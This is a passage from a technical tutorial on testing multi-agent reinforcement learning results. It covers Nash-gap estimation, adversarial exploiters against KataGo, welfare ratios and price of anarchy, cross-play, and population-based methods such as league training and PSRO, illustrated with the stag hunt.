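- The upper bound covers only deviations that are themselves Lipschitz continuous and do not randomise.

Neural network strategies usually satisfy the condition on the opponents. When the condition fails, the method can miss a large gain. In one of the paper's examples, a follower rewards a leader with 1 if the leader plays exactly $\sqrt{2}$, and with −1 otherwise. No grid point equals $\sqrt{2}$, so the estimated best payoff is −1 at every level of precision.

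The paper's own auctions do not meet the condition on payoffs, because a bidder's payoff jumps when its bid passes its rival's and it wins the item. The other two models, an elimination contest and a price competition between two firms, have similar jumps. The evidence for these games is therefore experimental. Pieroth and colleagues ran the verifier on a two-stage auction whose equilibrium they knew, where the true gain is zero. With too few simulations the estimate was much too high, because the method picks the bids that happened to do best in the sample. With enough simulations it was slightly negative, because a step function does a little worse than the smooth equilibrium strategy, and it approached zero as the grid became finer.

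A finite grid can also miss a real loss. In the price competition, the second firm sets its price after seeing the first's. Its PPO strategy lost 0.0435 compared with the known equilibrium, about 2% of its expected profit, but the verifier estimated its gain from deviating as −0.0031. When the firms' costs were uncertain and related, the estimates for the second firm fell as low as −0.086. The true gain is never negative, so the grid made the lowest estimate at least 0.086 too low, and the verifier could not have detected an incentive to deviate smaller than that.

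In most of the auctions the estimates were far smaller, often below 0.002 when an item was worth at most 1. The verifier is most useful where no one has derived an equilibrium. In a two-stage auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, three identical bidders always learned different strategies. Two of them bid more than in the standard symmetric equilibrium and the third bid less, yet all three earned nearly the same. By the verifier's estimate, none could gain more than about 0.001 by changing strategy. Pieroth and colleagues knew of no earlier work that reported this equilibrium.

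### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A verifier of this kind is infeasible for Go, so the only available test is to train exploiters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned by self-play and, with search, was far stronger than any human player. Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, and one might also expect self-play to remove any weakness that is easy to find.

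The exploiter played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not read its weights. The exploiter's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A randomly initialised network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which leaves it little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained the exploiter against a KataGo version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as the exploiter improved. An exploiter trained only against the final version might have learned nothing, which would have suggested that KataGo was hard to exploit.

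The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could still cost it the game. The modified program was almost as strong, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

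They repeated the attack on the modified version and found a different weakness. The new exploiter got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, the exploiter won 1,007 of 1,052 games. Against the original KataGo at ten million positions per move, the exploiter won 72% of games.

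If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, perfect play by both sides earns 0 on average. The attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

The size of this bound depends heavily on the exploiter. Against a KataGo that examined eight positions per move, the first exploiter won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly and 15% when it used an approximation that took less compute. KataGo was equally exploitable in both cases, so a researcher who had tried only the approximation could have wrongly concluded that a little search was enough to protect it.

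Ordinary matches had not revealed the problem because the exploiters are poor Go players. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cycles should become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, and their result is a clear counterexample. The same exploiter also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat such programs consistently.

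Banning early passing stopped the first exploiter but left the ring weakness in place. In the 2023 version of the paper, KataGo networks trained specifically against the ring attack were still vulnerable to it. These results do not show how well later networks resist the attack. To test a later defence, researchers would have to train a new exploiter against the defended program, because a program can learn to beat the old exploiter without becoming much harder to exploit.

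### A zero gap at the worse equilibrium

All of these methods estimate how much one agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap is zero at all three equilibria of the stag hunt, but each hunter earns 1 when both play Hare, about 2.83 when both play Stag with probability 11/12, and 4 when both always play Stag.

The same ambiguity appears in a larger game, the price competition studied by Pieroth and colleagues. When the firms' costs were related, the first firm's price varied across random seeds, mostly between 2.2 and 3.7. They take this as a sign that the game has several approximate equilibria, and a small estimated gain is no reason to prefer one of them.

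A perfect exploiter trained against a partner who always plays Hare learns to play Hare and gains exactly nothing.

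## Testing whether an equilibrium is a good one

The Nash gap does not separate Hare–Hare from Stag–Stag, so judging an equilibrium requires comparing payoffs, and the verdict can depend on the measure.

### Good by what measure?

The most common measure is total welfare, the sum of the agents' returns. Another is the return of the worst-off agent. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists both as typical welfare functions. Outcomes can also be compared by Pareto dominance, which doesn't reduce the returns to one number. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if no agent gets less and at least one gets more.

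Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and both get 0 if their choices differ. If their choices match, they get:

| Both choose | First agent | Second agent | Total welfare | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| **B** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

All three matching outcomes are strict equilibria. A–A has the highest total welfare but the lowest payoff for the worst-off agent. B–B Pareto-dominates C–C, but A–A cannot be Pareto-ranked against either, because it is the best of the three for the first agent and the worst for the second.

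Weighting the agents' payoffs differently can also change the ranking. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) defines welfare as a weighted sum of the agents' returns. If the second agent's payoff counts double in this game, B–B scores 12 and A–A scores 11.

In a team with a common reward, the measures always rank equilibria the same way, and in the stag hunt they all rank Stag–Stag highest. When the agents' interests differ, the designer has to choose a measure before running any test.

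Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, use the term "Pareto–Nash equilibrium" for games in which each agent has several objectives. At such an equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its own objectives by changing its policy alone without worsening another. With one objective per agent, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so Hare–Hare qualifies even though both agents would do better at Stag–Stag.

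### The welfare ratio and the price of anarchy

Chen, Zhang and Doan, in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, score a set of policies by its welfare ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_i J_i(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} \sum_i J_i(\pi')}$$

The ratio is 2/8, or 25%, at Hare–Hare and 100% at Stag–Stag. The paper calls it the price of anarchy of a policy, whereas the classical price of anarchy is a property of the game. Garrido-Merchán defines the classical quantity as the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so for the stag hunt it is 4 even if the hunters have reached Stag–Stag. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and here it is 1.

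A low welfare ratio can mean that the learners reached a bad equilibrium, or that the game has no good one. One of Garrido-Merchán's examples has two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so all drivers take it and each spends an hour. A planner would split them evenly, for an average of 45 minutes. Retraining cannot close this gap, because the game has no better equilibrium. A toll on the second road equivalent to $x$ hours of travel would close the gap.

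The welfare ratio also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the stag hunt leaves the game strategically the same but raises the ratio at Hare–Hare from 25% to 22/28, or 79%. The shortfall in reward stays at 3 per hunter, so it is worth reporting alongside the ratio.

### A lower bound for smooth games

Chen, Zhang and Doan prove a lower bound on the welfare ratio for games in which one agent's choices have only a limited effect on the others' returns. Write $J(\pi) = \sum_i J_i(\pi)$ for total welfare. A Markov game is $(\alpha,\beta)$-smooth if, for every two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

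$$\sum_i J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; \alpha\, J(\pi') - \beta\, J(\pi)$$

The left side is the sum, over all agents, of what each agent earns when it alone switches from $\pi$ to its part of $\pi'$. The paper requires the inequality to hold from every starting state, and averaging over starting states gives the form above.

The bound covers approximate equilibria in a relative sense, in which every agent already earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times what it would earn after any change of its own policy:

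$$J_i(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

The paper's printed definition has the inequality the wrong way round. It requires the best deviation to earn at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the current return, which no policy with a positive return satisfies for $\varepsilon > 0$, because an agent can always keep its current policy. The proof uses the form given here.

Let $\pi^*$ be the policies with the highest total welfare, and assume this welfare is positive and $\beta$ is not negative. Then

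$$J(\pi) = \sum_i J_i(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_i J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\big[\alpha J(\pi^*) - \beta J(\pi)\big]$$

The first inequality applies the equilibrium condition to each agent's switch to $\pi_i^*$, and the second applies smoothness. Moving the $\beta$ term to the left and dividing gives

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*)} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha}{1+(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta}$$

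At an exact equilibrium the bound is $\alpha/(1+\beta)$.

The original stag hunt is not smooth for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because some of its totals are negative. With 10 added to every payoff, it is smooth for $\alpha = 11/9$ and $\beta = 14/9$, which give the strongest bound, 11/23 or about 48%. The true ratio at Hare–Hare is then 79%, so the bound holds but is loose. If each hunter can still gain up to about 11% by switching ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), the bound falls to 46%.

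Smoothness gives only weak guarantees in games where agents must coordinate closely. In the shared-reward game that gives a reward of $K$ for A–A, 1 for B–B and 0 for a mismatch, an agent that switches alone from B–B to A earns 0. The definition therefore requires $\alpha \le \beta/K$, which puts the bound below $1/K$. This is consistent with the true ratio of $1/K$, but when $K$ is large it guarantees very little of the optimal reward. The theorem is more useful in games like road traffic, where an agent can benefit from its part of the optimal plan even if the others do not follow theirs.

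### Natural gradient on a coordination game

Chen, Zhang and Doan also measured the ratio in an extension of Zhang, Ren and Li's two-network game to 2, 3 and 5 agents. Each agent chooses state 0 or state 1 and ends up in the chosen state 90% of the time. The shared reward is 3 when enough agents are in state 0, 2 when enough are in state 1, and 0 or 1 when they are nearly evenly split. With two agents, always choosing state 1 is an equilibrium that earns about two thirds of the optimum.

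One study compared plain softmax policy gradient, natural policy gradient, and a variant in which only the agent with the most to gain updates, moving close to its best response. All three methods used exact gradients and started from the same 10 random initial policies. Natural gradient had the highest welfare ratio overall, followed by the best-response variant and then plain softmax gradient.

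The methods ranked in the same order by how fast their Nash gap fell, so part of the difference in welfare may arise because plain softmax gradient was further from converging, rather than because it reached a worse equilibrium. Neural network policies trained by plain gradient reached higher welfare than softmax tables. With five agents, though, even the best neural variant stayed well below natural gradient, and that variant had an advantage because the researchers used the welfare ratio to choose its regularisation strength from five values.

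### Comparing with a single controller

Computing the welfare ratio requires the highest achievable total reward, which is known only for small or specially designed games. One way to find it is to solve the game for a single controller that receives the sum of the agents' rewards. When every agent sees the state, this problem has a deterministic optimal policy, which separate agents can carry out without communicating. The controller's optimum therefore equals the denominator of the ratio. The five-agent coordination game has only 32 states and 32 joint actions, so dynamic programming solves it easily.

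In larger games there are too many joint actions to solve for the controller exactly, so a researcher has to train it. If the trained controller earns clearly more than the separate learners, they are below the optimum. Finding no gain proves little, as with an exploiter.

Under partial observation, a controller that sees the full state can earn more than any set of agents that each see only part of it, so the gap between its return and the learners' return overstates what better training could recover. Garrido-Merchán lists the exact decentralised problem as NEXP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time solution.

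The controller's optimum may also not be an equilibrium. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe four cars at an intersection, each with its own goal about who crosses first. At most three can reach their goals, and only if the black car waits. But the black car can reach its own goal by moving into the gap that is always there behind the leading car. The best equilibrium their method finds satisfies two cars.

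One method learns candidate joint policies and checks them in decreasing order of total welfare. For each candidate, it tests whether the other agents could punish any deviating agent severely enough that it would not gain by deviating. The first candidate to pass is, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium. It has the highest welfare among the equilibria the search considered, but not necessarily among all equilibria of the game.

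### How many restarts are enough

A cheaper comparison is with the best result of many training runs from different random starts. If each run reaches a better equilibrium with probability $q$, then $m$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^m$. For Stag–Stag, uniform random starts and exact gradients give $q = 1/72$, or about 1.4%. Ten runs then all miss it with probability

$$(71/72)^{10} \approx 87\%$$

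Each run has a 1/72 chance of reaching the equilibrium where both players hunt stag, so a 95% chance of reaching it at least once takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(71/72) \approx 214.2$ runs, which rounds up to 215. If a lone stag hunter got −100 instead of −10, it would take about 15,600 runs.

Agreement across seeds is weak evidence that no better equilibrium exists. If ten runs all end at the same equilibrium, the basins of the other equilibria could still together cover up to 26% of starting points, at 95% confidence. With a hundred agreeing runs, the limit falls to 3%.

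Even these figures assume that the starting policies are spread evenly. Neural policies usually start near 50%, so 215 such runs would probably all end at Hare–Hare. A useful search varies something that can move learners into another basin, such as the starting policies or, as in reward randomisation, the rewards.

Large numbers of restarts also take a lot of computing time. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that one run of independent PPO on the cooperative card game Yokai takes up to 9 hours on a graphics processor, so 215 runs would take up to 81 days on one processor.

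The best score from any other method can also serve as a comparison. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as programs and refine them by testing. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200, while agents trained by reinforcement learning with copies of themselves averaged 172. The optimum is therefore at least about 200, and the trained agents scored at most about 86% of it on average.

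### Letting several agents deviate together

A direct test for a worse equilibrium is to let a group of agents change their policies together while the rest stay fixed. For a group $C$, the largest gain that every member can share is

$$g_C(\pi) = \max_{\pi_C'}\; \min_{i \in C}\; \big[J_i(\pi_C', \pi_{-C}) - J_i(\pi)\big]$$

For a group of one, this is the gain used in the Nash gap. At Hare–Hare, each hunter's own gain is 0, but the pair's gain is 3 because the hunters can move to Stag–Stag together. At Stag–Stag, the individual and pair gains are all 0. A joint policy is a strong Nash equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann, if no group can make all its members better off by changing their policies together.

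In a large game, a researcher can train one controller for a group of agents while keeping the other agents' policies fixed, but the test is conclusive only if the group gains.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in total, and testing pairs may not be enough. Suppose three agents share a reward of 10 if all play A, 1 if all play B, and 0 otherwise. When all play B, the reward falls to 0 if one or two agents switch to A, but rises to 10 if all three switch. In a team with a common reward, it therefore makes sense to test the whole team first, which is the same as comparing with a single controller.

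A joint gain also does not prove that a better equilibrium exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors both gain by cooperating, but each would then gain more by defecting again. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses a definition by Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz that counts a joint deviation only if the new policies are themselves an equilibrium among the group's members. Mutual defection passes this test, but Hare–Hare in the stag hunt fails it. After finding a joint gain, one should therefore measure the Nash gap of the new policies.

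A strong equilibrium, from which no group of players can deviate together to every member's benefit, has a better welfare guarantee than an ordinary equilibrium. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, study games in which extra participation never lowers total welfare and each player earns at least what its participation adds to the total. In such a game with $n$ players, an ordinary equilibrium can have as little as $1/n$ of the optimal welfare, while a strong equilibrium always has at least half.

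The proof starts with a hypothetical switch by all players to the optimal policies. At a strong equilibrium, at least one player would not gain from this, so that player already earns at least what it would earn after the switch. Setting this player aside and repeating the argument with the rest eventually gives a lower bound on each player's current payoff. Adding the bounds gives the result. However, some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have no strong equilibrium.

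### Cross-play

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. For two players, Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of two runs, which produced policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, as

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi_2') + J(\pi_1', \pi_2)\big]$$

where $J$ is the common return. The self-play score is what each run's agents earn with their own training partners. If the average self-play score is much higher than the average cross-play score, the agents depend on conventions that they happened to form in training.

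*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two agents earn a reward if they pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. They pass every test so far, because the Nash gap is zero, no group can gain by changing its strategies, and the welfare ratio is 100%. But two agents from different training runs match only one time in nine, and earn 0.11 on average. Only the 0.9 lever has a reward different from all the others, so agents that have never met can both choose it and earn 0.9. The paper's Other-Play algorithm finds this solution by training each agent with partners whose equivalent options are randomly relabelled.

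The same problem appears in larger games. In the kitchen where self-trained agents averaged 172 with their training partners, pairs from different runs averaged 36. In another kitchen the scores were 154 and −55. The programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 in self-play and 196 in cross-play in the first kitchen. In three-player Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own hands, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play.

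Cross-play does not detect low returns. If every run of the stag hunt ends at Hare–Hare, two hunters from different runs earn 1 each, so the cross-play score equals the self-play score even though the hunters miss three quarters of the reward. If one run ends at Stag–Stag and another at Hare–Hare, pairing a hunter from each gives −10 and 3, which shows that the game has more than one equilibrium.

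In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five seeds did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, so they had no private conventions. This does not show that their common way of driving is the best one.

A few weak training runs can distort cross-play scores. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, with eight seeds each, and discarded the 11 versions with poor self-play scores. In one of the remaining versions, three of the eight seeds were still weak. If every seed plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so the researchers used each seed in only one pairing per version when estimating errors. They also found that cross-play scores cluster around several values, and a handful of seeds can miss some of them.

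The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of one program and 4.85 between separately written programs, so different seeds were a reasonable substitute for separate programs, at least for this algorithm and game. Chirra and colleagues caution that a high cross-play score between seeds is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. If agents will only work with the partners they trained with, an arbitrary convention does no harm.

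### From test results to a diagnosis

The table assumes that the Nash gap comes from an exact best response or from several strong exploiters.

| Nash gap | Other results | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above zero | Any, including a flat reward curve | Not an equilibrium: learning is cycling, has stalled, or is unfinished | The agent that always goes left |
| Near zero | A group gains by switching together, and its new policies also have a gap near zero | Suboptimal equilibrium | Hare–Hare |
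| Near zero | A group gains by switching together, but its members would then deviate | Conflicting incentives; a better equilibrium may not exist unless the rewards change | Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Near zero | A controller earns more in total, but no group tested gains | The optimum needs a larger group, makes some agents worse off, or uses information the agents lack | B–B in the game with payoffs 9 and 1 at A–A |
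| Near zero | All restarts agree, with no other comparison | Undecided; ten agreeing runs can miss basins covering up to 26% of starts | Stag hunt from ten random starts |
| Near zero | Welfare close to the controller's, cross-play far below self-play | Good return that depends on an arbitrary convention | Levers that pay 1 |
| Near zero | Welfare close to the controller's, cross-play close to self-play | Good equilibrium that separate runs share | Stag–Stag in every run |

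## Training populations of policies

When one run of the stag hunt ends at Hare–Hare, a designer can train many policies instead of one. Researchers use "population-based training" and similar names for four different procedures, which address different failures:

| Procedure | How it uses the population | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs | Each run learns alone, and the designer keeps the best | An unlucky starting point |
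| Hyperparameter evolution | Weak runs copy strong ones and change their training settings | Training settings that are wrong, or right only for part of the run |
| Opponent pools | Each learner plays against past or rival policies | Cycling, forgetting and exploitability |
| Double oracle and policy-space response oracles | Each round adds a best response to the pool | Exploitability in games with too many strategies to list |

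Parallel runs and hyperparameter evolution select policies by score, so they can favour Stag–Stag once a run has found it. The other two procedures search for policies that no opponent can exploit, a condition Hare–Hare already meets.

### Keeping the best of several runs

1. Start $N$ runs from different random policies.
2. Train each run separately.
3. Measure every run's return in the original game and keep the highest.

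With uniform random starts and exact gradients, each training run on the stag hunt has a 1 in 72 chance of reaching Stag–Stag, so the chance that at least one of 32 independent runs reaches it is 36%. If every policy starts with a near-50% chance of playing Stag, as neural policies usually do, no run reaches it, so selecting the best run does not help.

### Evolving the training settings

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, gave the name its narrowest meaning. Their method tunes hyperparameters, the settings that gradient steps do not adjust, such as the learning rate:

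1. Start several runs with random weights and random hyperparameters.
2. Train each run by gradient steps and measure its performance from time to time.
3. Once a run has trained for long enough since its last change, compare it with the others. If it is doing badly, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better run.
4. Perturb the copied hyperparameters at random, or draw new ones, and continue training.

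Population-based training takes no more wall-clock time than a single run, and it finds a schedule of hyperparameters instead of one fixed setting. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem, in which the aim is to maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$ but the gradient steps are taken on $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Two runs start at $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 0.9$, one with $h = (1,0)$ and the other with $h = (0,1)$. Each run shrinks only one coordinate, so the true objective stops at about 0.4. A run that changes its hyperparameters halfway can shrink both coordinates and approach 1.2.

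In the stag hunt, the result depends on how the designer scores the runs. Suppose one run out of 32 has reached Stag–Stag and the other 31 Hare–Hare. If each agent plays with its own training partner, the stag hunters score 4 and the hare hunters score 1, so the other runs copy the stag hunters. If agents play with partners from other runs, a stag hunter scores −10 every time and hare hunters average about 1.06, so the procedure deletes the only good policy. If no run has reached Stag–Stag, copying cannot create it. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the method as greedy.

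### Playing against a pool of opponents

A learner that trains only against its latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones, and then the players go round in circles. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, prevents this by keeping every past policy:

1. Put a first policy for each player in a pool.
2. Find each player's best response to an opponent drawn uniformly from the pool.
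3. Add the new policies to the pool and repeat.

In fictitious play, the mixture of all past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play also converges in potential games such as the stag hunt, but it can converge to the lower-payoff equilibrium, because every best response is Hare when both players start from Hare.

League training is a larger version of the same idea. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used it for AlphaStar, an agent that ranked above 99.8% of rated human players of the full game. Their procedure runs as follows:

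1. Start all agents from a policy that imitates human games, and regularly add frozen copies of them to the league.
2. Train the main agents in 35% of their games against one another's current versions, and in 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% go to past exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat.
3. Train "main exploiters" against the main agents only, to find their weaknesses. When an exploiter beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, add a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy.
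4. Train "league exploiters" against the whole league, to find strategies that no member can beat.

When a main agent plays past members, it meets the difficult ones more often. Agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_{AB})^p}{\sum_C (1-w_{AC})^p}$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the chance that $A$ beats $B$, and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest opponents. If $p=2$ and $A$ beats three opponents in 100%, 70% and 30% of games, it meets them 0%, 16% and 84% of the time.

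Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league on one map, with one of the game's three races. They measured forgetting by each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against. Agents trained by pure self-play averaged 46%, while those trained by any scheme that included past opponents averaged about 70%. Agents trained by fictitious play alone forgot little but learned slowly, reaching a rating of 1,143 against 1,519 for self-play. An equal mixture of self-play and prioritised past opponents reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

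This is good evidence that opponent pools reduce forgetting and exploitability, but it comes from a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value. In the stag hunt, the league's matchmaking would work against cooperation. A stag hunter does worst with hare hunters, so the league would pair it with them more often, and it would learn to hunt the hare.

### Adding one best response at a time

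The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, also keeps a pool, but solves a small game over the pool's members before each addition. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to games that need neural networks, under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Give each player a small pool of policies.
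2. Simulate every combination of policies and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Compute a meta-strategy from the table, which gives each policy in the pool a probability.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the others' meta-strategies. The opponents stay frozen, so this is an ordinary single-agent problem.
5. Add the new policies and repeat, until no new policy earns more than the current meta-strategy.

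Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table as its meta-strategy and computes exact best responses. PSRO allows approximate best responses and any rule for choosing the meta-strategy. Putting equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play, and putting full weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the method stops a cycle. From a pool containing only Rock, the best response is Paper. The equilibrium of the game with Rock and Paper is Paper, so the next addition is Scissors. The equilibrium now gives each action probability one third, and no response does better against it, so the algorithm stops, whereas self-play would have continued to Rock.

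When double oracle stops, no player can gain by deviating, so the result is an equilibrium of the full game. Double oracle may have to add every strategy before it stops, as it did here. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of rounds can be exponential in games with several moves and hidden information, and notes that exploitability can rise from round to round until the last. In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO mostly performed much worse than well-tuned policy gradient.

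### The stag hunt from different pools

Suppose both hunters start with a pool that contains only Hare. The payoff table has one cell, with 1 for each hunter, and the meta-strategy is Hare. Against Hare, Stag earns −10 and Hare earns 1, so the best response is Hare. Hare is already in the pool, so the algorithm stops without adding a policy. These best responses are exact, so more training would not change the outcome.

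Lanctot and colleagues start from a uniformly random policy instead. Against this policy, Stag earns −3 and Hare earns 2, so the algorithm adds Hare to the pool. Hare does better than the random policy against both members of the pool, so the new meta-strategy is Hare. The best response to Hare is Hare, so the algorithm stops at the same equilibrium.

If the pool already contains Stag, the result depends on the mixture and on the rule for the meta-strategy:

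| Starting pool | Rule for the meta-strategy | Partner plays Stag | Stag earns | Hare earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Any | 0% | −10 | 1 | Hare–Hare |
| 1 Stag, 1 Hare | Equal weights | 50% | −3 | 2 | Hare–Hare |
| 10 Stag, 1 Hare | Equal weights | 90.9% | 2.73 | 2.82 | Hare–Hare |
| 12 Stag, 1 Hare | Equal weights | 92.3% | 2.92 | 2.85 | Stag–Stag |
| 1 Stag, 1 Hare | Equilibrium with the lowest total payoff for pure strategies | 0% | −10 | 1 | Hare–Hare |
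| 1 Stag, 1 Hare | Equilibrium with the highest total payoff | 100% | 4 | 3 | Stag–Stag |

With equal weights, the threshold is 11/12, the same as for gradient learners. When the meta-strategy is an equilibrium, a pool with both actions contains the full game, so no response can improve on the meta-strategy, and the outcome depends only on the rule for choosing it.

Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium overfit to it when the game is not zero-sum. They therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability, which is $\gamma/2$ when the pool has two members. In their poker experiments, $\gamma = 0.4$ lowered the sum of the players' gains from deviating the most. In the stag hunt, this value would make a partner play Hare at least 20% of the time. Stag would then earn at most 1.2 on average and Hare 2.6, so the minimum rules out Stag–Stag.

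Two other proposals also fail when the pool contains only Hare. Bighashdel and colleagues say that researchers have done little work on finding several equilibria with PSRO, and suggest training a response to each equilibrium of the payoff table. With only Hare in the pool, the table has one cell and therefore one equilibrium. They also report that training responses to maximise the players' total payoff can steer the search towards higher welfare. But against a partner who plays Hare, the total is −7 for Stag and 2 for Hare, so this response is also Hare.

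### Rewarding policies for being different

A diversity objective adds a bonus to the new policy's return for differing from the pool. The bonus can measure differences in the states and actions the policy visits, or in its payoffs against the existing policies. If the bonus is fixed, Stag enters the Hare-only pool when the bonus exceeds 11, which is the loss from hunting the stag alone. The designer must still choose a rule that selects Stag–Stag from the larger payoff table. In a bigger game, a bonus of that size would also reward many policies that differ from the pool but perform badly.

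One measure of diversity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For $N$ policies, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j \,\|\, \bar\pi)\big]$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average policy, KL again measures how far one distribution lies from another, and the expectation is over states. Two hunters who both toss a coin score zero, because they behave alike. If one always hunts the stag and the other always hunts the hare, they get the maximum score for a pair. Maximum-entropy population training uses the entropy, or randomness, of the average policy instead, which by itself does not distinguish these two pairs.

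### Partners of different skill for work with strangers

Diverse pools are more clearly useful when an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. Most methods first build a varied population and then train one agent as a best response to it. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains 32 agents, each by playing with copies of itself. It saves three versions of each agent: untrained, fully trained, and the version whose reward is closest to half the final level. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from these 96 frozen policies.

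Unskilled partners make an agent more robust, but they can also make it more cautious. Suppose all the fully trained and half-trained partners in an FCP pool always hunt the stag, and the untrained ones do so half the time. A partner drawn at random then hunts the stag 83% of the time. In the one-shot game, the best response is Hare, although two thirds of the pool would cooperate reliably. Over many rounds, an agent can observe its partner before deciding. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to do this by limiting what each partner can do, so the agent has to explore which conventions its partner supports.

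Lanctot and colleagues measured how much reward agents lose when paired with partners from separate training runs. On their hardest laser-tag map, independent learners lost 71.7% of their reward, while agents trained by a parallel version of PSRO lost 15.0%. But in a task where both agents must reach their destinations, the PSRO agents scored lower with their own partners than the independent learners did, 90 compared with 109.

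*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CECP, a method that varies both the partners and the kitchens in Overcooked. The pool contains partners from early, middle and late stages of training, and the final agent also learns to predict the next state, which depends on what its partner does. In two kitchens, 73 people played with CECP and five other agents, including FCP. CECP earned the highest average return in both, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained in each.

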